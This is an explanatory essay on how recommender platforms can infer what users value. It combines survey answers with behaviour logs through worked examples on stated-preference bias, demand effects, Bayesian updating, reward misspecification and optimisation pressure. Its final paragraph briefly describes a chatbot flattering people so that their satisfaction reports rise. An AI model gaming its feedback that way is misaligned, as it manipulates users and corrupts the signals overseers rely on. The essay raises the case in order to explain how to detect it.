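John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined the results of 29 experiments and found that people overstated the value of things by a factor of about three on average, and by less for private goods than for public ones. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) analysed 28 studies that used the same method for real and hypothetical offers. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35, but a few studies found very large gaps, which raised the average.

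These results don't provide a reliable correction. If Dana says she would pay $15 a month for a feed without gossip, dividing by three gives $5, but dividing by 1.35 gives about $11. Either figure could be wrong for Dana, because the ratios describe groups and vary between studies.

A better remedy is to give the answer real consequences. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way to do this in 1964. Dana states the most she would pay for a month of cooking lessons, and a computer then draws a random price. If the drawn price is no higher than her answer, she buys the lessons at the drawn price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

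Suppose the lessons are worth $8 to her. If she says $12 and the computer draws a price of $11, she overpays by $3. If she says $5 and it draws $6, she misses a bargain. Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by telling the truth.

A platform could do something similar without money by telling users that their answers will determine their feeds for the next week. Dana would then have a reason to think about whether she would watch the news she asks for. This would discourage careless answers, but it wouldn't settle which of her preferences should count. She might choose the news on Sunday, knowing that the choice will change her feed, and regret it by Monday evening.

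### When answers have consequences

Letting answers affect the outcome can also encourage people to exaggerate to get the result they want. Suppose Dana and her father share an account, and the site sets the proportion of news to the average of what they ask for. Dana wants 40% and her father wants 100%. If both are honest, they get 70%. If Dana says 0%, they get 50%, which is closer to what she wants.

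With three people, the site could use the middle answer instead. If Dana's sister wants 20%, the middle answer is 40%, and nobody can bring it closer to their own ideal by lying. But the result doesn't reflect how far the others are from it or how much they care.

On a large platform, people also try to influence what strangers see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Twitter users reported posts and dismissed them to benefit themselves, their accounts or a cause. Some platforms limit how much any one person's feedback counts, and others have considered giving users trust scores. Even surveying random users doesn't rule this out, because those selected may answer tactically if they know the survey can suppress a post.

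Even someone with a private feed can have a reason to exaggerate. Dana may want only a little less gossip but expect the site to give her request too little weight, so she asks for none. One of Kim and colleagues' participants "liked" a post about a conspiracy theory and then received a flood of similar ones. Someone with that experience may start to choose answers based on how they expect the algorithm to respond.

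### Wording and scales

Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a video was "worth your time" sets a low standard, so one that filled a dull five minutes can get nearly the same rating as one that changed how someone cooks. The ratings then give a ranking system little information about which good videos are best.

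YouTube tried to spread the answers out with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". This helps separate good videos from excellent ones, but the scale has only one negative option, so it gives little detail about bad videos. A barely interested user could also choose "good", the second-lowest rating, and a company counting positive answers would still count that user as satisfied.

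Some people agree with almost any statement, a habit that psychologists call acquiescence. A site can estimate its effect by showing half its users "This video was worth my time" and the other half "This video was a waste of my time". Suppose 70% agree with the first and 45% agree with the second. If everyone answered by content alone, the two figures would add up to 100%, so the extra 15 points suggest that about 15% of people would agree with both statements. Among the others, about 65% found the video worth their time ((70 − 15) / 85). This corrects the average, but it doesn't show which users would agree with both.

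People also differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale. Dana might give a 5 to anything she enjoys, while her father saves it for a few programmes a year. Paulhus and Vazire suggest making everyone use the same distribution of answers. Kim and colleagues' coins work similarly, because giving more to one post leaves fewer for the others. But the coins show only which posts a person prefers to the others, and everyone has to spend all ten even if none of the posts is worth seeing.

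Such habits can also vary between cultures. Paulhus and Vazire report that people of Asian heritage tend to give more moderate answers, and they advise caution about cultural differences found only in surveys. A global platform that compares average ratings between countries may therefore be comparing how people use the scale.

### When the question contains a policy

The choice of question can determine the result even when the question is clear and the answers are honest. Suppose 80% of people like a cruel joke about a politician, but only 30% think it is good for the world. A platform that asks whether people like the joke will promote it, while one that asks whether it is good for the world will demote it, and both can say they followed their users' wishes.

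Facebook's "good for the world" question may be an example. Former employees claim the company chose it because the answers matched existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document in which the question was "meant to support demotion models" that would reduce negative experiences. If the claim is right, Facebook had decided which kind of content to demote before it surveyed users.

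Reducing misinformation may still be a good policy, and checking a new question against existing measures is a normal way to test it. But the agreement between the question and those measures is no longer independent evidence that users support the policy. A platform could make its choice easier to judge by publishing the other questions it tried and how each would have changed its ranking.

### What people know about their own use

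Some questions ask for facts that people don't know. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that compared people's reports of their media use with logs from their devices. The correlation was only about 0.38, so the reports account for roughly 14% of the variation in logged use. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated even more weakly with the logs.

A sincere goal can be misleading if the person misjudges their own behaviour. If Dana says she is happy with her usual hour a day, but her log shows two, a site can't tell whether she is happy with one hour or two. It would do better to show her the log, which is more accurate than her estimate of how long she watched, and ask whether the time was worthwhile, since she can judge that better than the site can infer it from the log.

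The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2024) goes further in *Watch What Users Do, Don't Listen to What They Say*, arguing that designers should trust behaviour because people forget what they did, guess what they will do and make up opinions when asked. For example, he says many YouTube users complain about recommendations for videos they have already seen, but click on them more often than on new ones. The problems he lists are real, and the evidence that people construct preferences supports part of his argument. But the clicks don't show that the complaints are mistaken, because someone can click on a familiar song every evening and still wish the site would help them find new ones.

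### Do people say what researchers want to hear?

People may also try to help researchers by giving the answers they think the study needs. This is called a demand effect, and it differs from social desirability because the answer that helps a researcher may not be the one that makes the respondent look good. Experiments suggest that demand effects are often small.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 participants, and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. They then calculated:

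Demand effect = result among people told the hypothesis − result among people not told

In one experiment, participants chose between news stories from different outlets. The researchers told some of them that people were expected to favour outlets friendly to their own party, and told others the opposite. Neither message made participants more likely to confirm the expectation. In later experiments, a 25-cent bonus for giving the expected answer sometimes changed the results, but had no detectable effect on average.

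Inattention may explain part of this. Many participants couldn't identify the hypothesis a few minutes after reading it, and *Hey Participants in Survey Experiments Aren't Paying Attention* (2019), a statistics blog post, suggests demand effects may look small only because people aren't concentrating. If so, the finding is less reassuring, because careless answers are also a problem.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) reports experiments with about 19,000 participants. The researchers told some participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher number than they normally would, and asked others to choose a lower one. The average gap between the two groups ranged from about 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, depending on the task. When the researchers only said what they expected, the gap was about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Real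 payments made little difference to how strongly people responded, so attaching real consequences to answers may not stop people from giving the answers they think researchers want.

The method also gives a range for what people would have said without any pressure. Suppose a site asks users to rate their feeds, and prompts some to answer higher and others lower. The old feed averages 3.3 under the downward prompt and 3.5 under the upward one, and the new feed averages 3.6 and 3.8. If the prompts were stronger than any pressure the users already felt, the improvement is between 3.6 − 3.5 = 0.1 and 3.8 − 3.3 = 0.5, so the new feed is better even in the worst case.

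A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design normally deals with them. In most trials of a ranking algorithm, users don't know which version they have, so any wish to please the company should affect both groups about equally.

Trials in which people know what has changed deserve more caution. The participants who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election knew they had left and may have guessed that the researchers expected them to feel better. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations, which is less than the gap that even mild prompts produced in the experiments by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth. This doesn't show that demand caused the improvement, but a demand effect that would normally seem small can still matter when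 the measured benefit is smaller.

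## Combining answers with behaviour

Behaviour and answers go wrong for different reasons, so a system that has both should be able to learn more than it could from either. Averaging them would be a poor way to combine them, because it gives a guarded answer as much weight as a frank one. Bayes' rule weighs each piece of evidence by how likely it would be if the person held particular values:

Belief in a set of values ∝ prior belief × P(behaviour | values) × P(answers | values)

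The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(behaviour | values) is the probability that someone with those values would behave as this person did. The behaviour model gives that probability, and the report model gives the probability that someone with those values would answer as this person did.

### What the night-scroller's answer is worth

Someone who scrolls until midnight every night may value scrolling more than sleep, or may value sleep more but give in. Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely at first. Both predict the scrolling perfectly, so observing it leaves the odds even, and only the person's answer about what they value can change them.

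Suppose that someone who values sleep says "I would rather sleep" with probability 0.9, and someone who values scrolling says it with probability 0.2. If the night-scroller says it, the probability that they value sleep rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. But because going to bed early sounds responsible, social pressure might raise the probability that someone who values scrolling says it to 0.6. The answer would then raise the probability that the night-scroller values sleep only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

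The difference can change what a system should do. Suppose that stopping the feed at eleven is worth 4 points to a user who values sleep and −4 to one who values scrolling, while a reminder that the user can dismiss is worth 3 and −0.5 respectively. If the probability that the user values sleep is 82%, stopping the feed is slightly better on average (2.6 points against 2.4). If it is 60%, the reminder is twice as good (1.6 against 0.8).

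More answers would not show which report model is right. Suppose 70% of a large group of night-scrollers say they would rather sleep, and people who value sleep say this 90% of the time. If people who value scrolling say it 20% of the time, then 71% of the group value sleep. If they say it 60% of the time, only 33% do. Both report models fit the survey exactly, so asking people moves the identification problem from the behaviour model to the report model without solving it.

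The move is still useful because researchers can vary the pressure on an answer more easily than they can vary someone's self-control. If they could survey the same group without any pressure, the share would stay at 70% under the first account but fall to 43% under the second. An anonymous survey comes close to this test, except for people who deceive themselves.

The formula also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know a person's values. If the night-scroller gave the same answer five times, and each answer had an independent chance of being wrong, even the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 would raise the belief above 99.9%. But someone who is embarrassed the first time will probably be embarrassed the other times too, so five answers may provide little more evidence than one.

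### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one formula for all these probabilities. They treat anything a person does or says as a choice from a set of options, and work out what each option would lead to:

P(choice | reward) ∝ exp(β × reward of what the choice leads to)

This is the exponential rule from the behaviour model at the start, with β measuring how reliably the person picks the better option.

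Their examples come from robotics. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it alone, so the system can infer that they would rather it stay still than do whatever it was about to do. An untrodden carpet is also evidence of what people in the house want, because they could have walked across it. The options a person passed over also help to interpret speech. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

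The formula applies directly when a person's answer affects what happens, as when a site stops the feed at eleven for anyone who says they would rather sleep. If nothing depends on the answer, the formula predicts that people will answer at random. A report model for ordinary surveys therefore has to include other rewards, such as telling the truth or looking responsible.

Suppose the wish to look responsible multiplies everyone's odds of saying "sleep" by six. The share who say it then rises from 20% to 60% among people who value scrolling, and from 90% to 98% among people who value sleep. "I would rather sleep" now raises the probability that the night-scroller values sleep to 62%, much as before. But "I would rather scroll" lowers it to 4%, compared with 11% without that pressure, so the embarrassing answer deserves more weight than the flattering one.

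The formula can also help a system decide when a question is worth the interruption. Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the type of feedback that should reduce uncertainty the most, after allowing for the burden of getting it. In the night-scroller's case, there is one bit of uncertainty, and another identical night in the log would not reduce it. Asking should reduce it by about 0.40 bits if people who value scrolling claim to prefer sleep 20% of the time, and by about 0.09 bits if they claim it 60% of the time.

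### When the model of the person is wrong

Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person may do more harm than one whose designer specified the reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out mathematically how wrong a behaviour model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. They assume unlimited data and judge the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker standard is that the same behaviour is best under both the inferred and true rewards. The stronger one is that both rewards rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

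| Behaviour model | Gets the best behaviour right | Gets the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| The person follows the exponential rule | If the best action is still the one they take most often | Only if nothing but β is wrong |

The exponential rule therefore works for someone who makes many mistakes but usually acts on their values. It fails for someone who values sleep but stays up scrolling most nights. Similarly, a report model which assumes that people usually tell the truth will be right about those who value scrolling if 20% of them claim to prefer sleep, but if 60% do, it will conclude that they value sleep and give that conclusion a higher probability as answers accumulate.

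Skalse and Abate also find that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future. The night-scroller's choice to keep scrolling shows only that they value scrolling more than w times as much as sleep, where w is the weight they give to the next day. An observer who assumes that w is 0.9 will conclude that scrolling is worth at least 90% as much as sleep. If w is really 0.5, scrolling may be worth barely more than half as much. Skalse and Abate call their finding surprising, since researchers typically choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

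These results concern exact agreement. A slightly wrong discount rate presumably produces a slightly wrong reward, but Skalse and Abate leave open how the errors grow. Their theorems show that inferences from an imperfect model aren't guaranteed to be correct, without showing that every such inference is badly wrong.

### Calibrating common signals with a rare one

A platform can avoid modelling the whole person if it has one signal it trusts. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) applies this idea to how millions of Twitter users responded to notifications about tweets. Users could tap "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody does this to a tweet they value. They called this rare signal an "anchor" and used it to estimate how well clicks, replies and other common behaviour indicate that a user values a tweet.

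Suppose people tap "See less often" on 2% of the tweets they don't value and on none of the tweets they do. If they tap it on 0.6% of the tweets they replied to, then they didn't value 0.6% / 2% = 30% of those tweets, so there is a 70% chance that they value a tweet they reply to.

This calculation goes wrong if other behaviour affects the chance of a tap. Many people open a tweet to find out what it is before they reject it. Suppose people tap on 4% of the unwanted tweets they open. A tap rate of 1.2% among opened tweets then means that 30% were unwanted, but a model that still used the 2% figure would estimate 60%. Before the researchers allowed for this in the Twitter data, their model put the probability that a user valued a tweet at 0.32 after a click and 0.57 after a reply. The model started from 0.5, so it was treating a click as a sign that the user did not value the tweet. After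 the change, the figures were 0.65 and 0.93.

The final model also captured combinations that a fixed number of points per action would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value when the user had opened the app through the notification (0.91), but not when they clicked the notification while already in the app (0.64).

The estimates for clicks also depend heavily on another assumption, about which notifications users value. To estimate how often people click on tweets they value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications Twitter sent at random with notifications its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people clicked on 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones, the estimated click rate for valued notifications would be 30%. This method would attribute all the extra clicks to value, even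 if the algorithm got them by choosing tweets that provoke outrage. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call the step a heuristic.

They judged the results by whether the pattern made sense, and suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers as a further check. The choice of anchor determines what "value" means. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip but wishes they didn't may never tap "See less often", so the model would count the gossip as valuable.

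### Inferring lasting value from return visits

"See less often" is still a kind of answer, although users volunteer it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to do without answers. They assume that a useful session makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while the pull of a merely moreish one soon wears off. In their model, each session raises the rate of later visits by:

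a₁ × b₁ × exp(−b₁t) + a₂ × b₂ × exp(−b₂t)

Here t is the time since the session, a₁ and a₂ are the total extra visits due to impulse and to value, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. The table measures time in days and uses an assumed total of 0.4 extra visits for each effect, along with the speeds from the researchers' simulations (4 for impulse and 1 for value).

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day from impulse | Extra visits per day from value |
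|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| One day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Extra visits within a few hours therefore come mostly from impulse, and extra visits the next day mostly from value. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an algorithm can separate the two effects using only what people saw and when they came back. The proof requires that the effects fade at different speeds, that the recommendations are varied, and that what the site shows does not depend on when the person visited before. The last condition is difficult to meet for a site that learns from each visit.

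The method worked on synthetic data that the researchers generated from the same model. In one experiment it learned from about a million visits by a single simulated user. A real person making ten visits a day would take 280 years to make that many. A platform could pool data from similar users, but would then learn less about each one.

This is the most direct challenge to the claim that a system has to ask. The proof shows that a log can contain two separable patterns, but the researchers assume that the slower one represents value. They explicitly leave out long-term addiction, so their model could fail to distinguish someone who has scrolled every night for five years and regrets it from someone whose evenings are well spent. The experiment that paid people to use social media less showed that habits also fade slowly. A platform could check what the slow pattern means by surveying some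 of the people who show it, but that still relies on asking.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine choices with ratings. They give each item an enrichment u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it:

Choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

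Rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

The main assumption is that f is larger than c, because people think more when they rate something than when they choose it. The simulations typically used 0.75 for f and 0.25 for c. Suppose that for Dana, a gossip clip has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9, and a cooking lesson has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 3. The clip gets a choice score of 7.25 and a rating score of 3.75, while the lesson gets 4.25 and 6.75. Dana therefore watches the clip but rates the lesson higher. A site that knew c and f could solve the two equations to recover u and v.

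The same scores would also fit c = 0.75, f = 0.25, and a clip with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2. So the conclusion that Dana is better off with the lesson depends on assuming that her ratings are more reflective than her choices. That assumption is false if she gives star ratings as thoughtlessly as she swipes.

Even a site that knew what was best for Dana could fail to help her by recommending it. One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it four months later without having watched it. A recommender therefore has to consider what people will do if they ignore its suggestion. The researchers' rule is to recommend the item with the highest value of:

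P(chosen) × u + (1 − P(chosen)) × enrichment of what the person would do instead

Suppose that at eight o'clock Dana would otherwise scroll through another app, with an enrichment of 1, and at eleven she would otherwise sleep, with an enrichment of 9:

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Chance she watches it | Expected enrichment at eight | Expected enrichment at eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clip | 2 | 90% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
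| Celebrity cooking show | 6 | 60% | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Cooking lesson | 8 | 20% | 2.4 | 8.8 |

The celebrity cooking show is best at eight o'clock, because it is tempting enough to keep her off the other app. At eleven the lesson is best, mainly because she will probably ignore it and go to bed.

Anwar and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if the platform knows all the quantities. In practice the platform has to find out how enriching people's alternatives are, and the researchers suggest brief surveys for this. The method therefore relies on two kinds of answers, which supports the case for asking people.

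In simulations with 1,000 users, the rule gave people more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks. Ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the platform's content was more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, because people ignored the highly rated items and did something less enriching instead. A platform that ranked by answers alone could therefore leave its users worse off.

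A second test used real film ratings from a public dataset, but Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment, and tested their rule in a simulation built from their own estimates. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) report that pairing an engagement-seeking module with one that discourages long sessions reduced addiction-like behaviour, but their users were also simulated.

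### Which source to trust when they conflict

A joint model of answers and behaviour will always resolve a conflict between the two, but how it does so depends on its assumptions. Those assumptions can be tested with evidence from outside the model.

| Test | How it works | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement | People try the feed their answers imply and the feed their behaviour implies, then say which they would keep | They are better judges afterwards, and neither feed has changed what they value |
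| Costly commitment | People can give something up now to make themselves follow their answer later | The self that commits should overrule the self that is tempted, and the person can afford the cost |
| Stability across wordings | Researchers ask the same thing in several ways on different days | The biases differ between wordings |
| Prediction of outcomes | Researchers check whether answers or behaviour better predict something that happens later, such as how rested people are | Someone has already decided which outcome matters |

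When people are asked later which feed they endorse, they may prefer whichever one they happened to get. Suppose a platform randomly assigns people to one of two feeds for a month, and 70% of each group then want to keep the feed they have. The result would show that people get used to a feed, or that each feed has changed their tastes, but not which feed suited their original values.

Making a commitment is much stronger evidence of what someone values than not making one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the night-scroller values sleep, and that 30% of people who value sleep would pay for software that locks their phone at eleven, compared with 5% of people who value scrolling. If the night-scroller pays, the probability that they value sleep rises to 90%. If they don't, it falls only to about 53%, because most people who value sleep wouldn't pay either. They may also never have considered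 it, as the experiment with time limits suggests.

Checking whether an answer stays the same across wordings can rule out answers that depend on a single phrase, but it can't settle a conflict between an answer and a habit. The night-scroller may say they want to sleep however the question is worded, yet they scroll every night. Dana may say she wants the news every time, because her father's opinion influences her however the site asks.

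Whether people's answers or their behaviour is the better predictor can depend on the outcome. Behaviour will probably better predict whether they open the app tomorrow, while their answers may better predict how rested they feel at work.

Researchers can also try to find out why people act or answer as they do. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter users "favourited" tweets for reasons unrelated to value, such as bookmarking them or ending a conversation. Asking people to think aloud while they use a feed or answer a survey would let researchers test the behaviour model and the report model directly, although people don't always know their own reasons.

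Because these tests rely on different assumptions, agreement between them is much better evidence than getting the same result by repeating one test. If the night-scroller pays for the lock, is glad of it a month later and sleeps better, no single bias easily explains all three. When the tests disagree, a system can keep both possibilities open and prefer actions that are easy to reverse, such as the reminder the user can dismiss.

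### How optimising a predicted answer degrades it

A platform that trusts people's answers usually has to predict them for millions of items that nobody has rated. The predictions may be accurate on average and still fail when the platform picks the highest-scoring items, because those scores are the most likely to be too high.

Suppose a site has 10,000 videos and a model that predicts what share of viewers will be satisfied with each. The predictions are right for 9,900 of the videos. These satisfy 60% of viewers on average, and the best 900 of them satisfy 85%. The remaining 100 videos on the site are clickbait. The model predicts that they will satisfy 95% of viewers, but they satisfy only 30%.

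| Videos the site shows | Predicted satisfaction | Actual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 60% | 60% |
| The top 1,000 | 86% | 80% |
| The top 100 | 95% | 30% |

Choosing the top tenth improves people's evenings, but choosing the top hundredth makes them much worse, even though the predicted score keeps rising. In practice the problem would grow, because creators who noticed what the site promoted would make more clickbait.

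Predictions can also go out of date without anyone exploiting them. Milli and colleagues point out that when Twitter videos began to play automatically, watching one presumably became a weaker signal. Return visits can be an unreliable target too. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform which maximises daily users might make every session just moreish enough to bring people back.

A platform can limit the damage by giving the predicted answer less weight and by continuing to survey people about the items it ranks highest. Showing a few items at random also helps, because the model then gets answers about items it would never have chosen. These measures detect wrong predictions, but they don't help when the system has learned to change the answers people give. A chatbot that flatters people may get sincere reports of satisfaction, and a model could predict those reports perfectly. Detecting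 this requires checking an outcome that the system isn't trained to improve, such as whether its advice worked.
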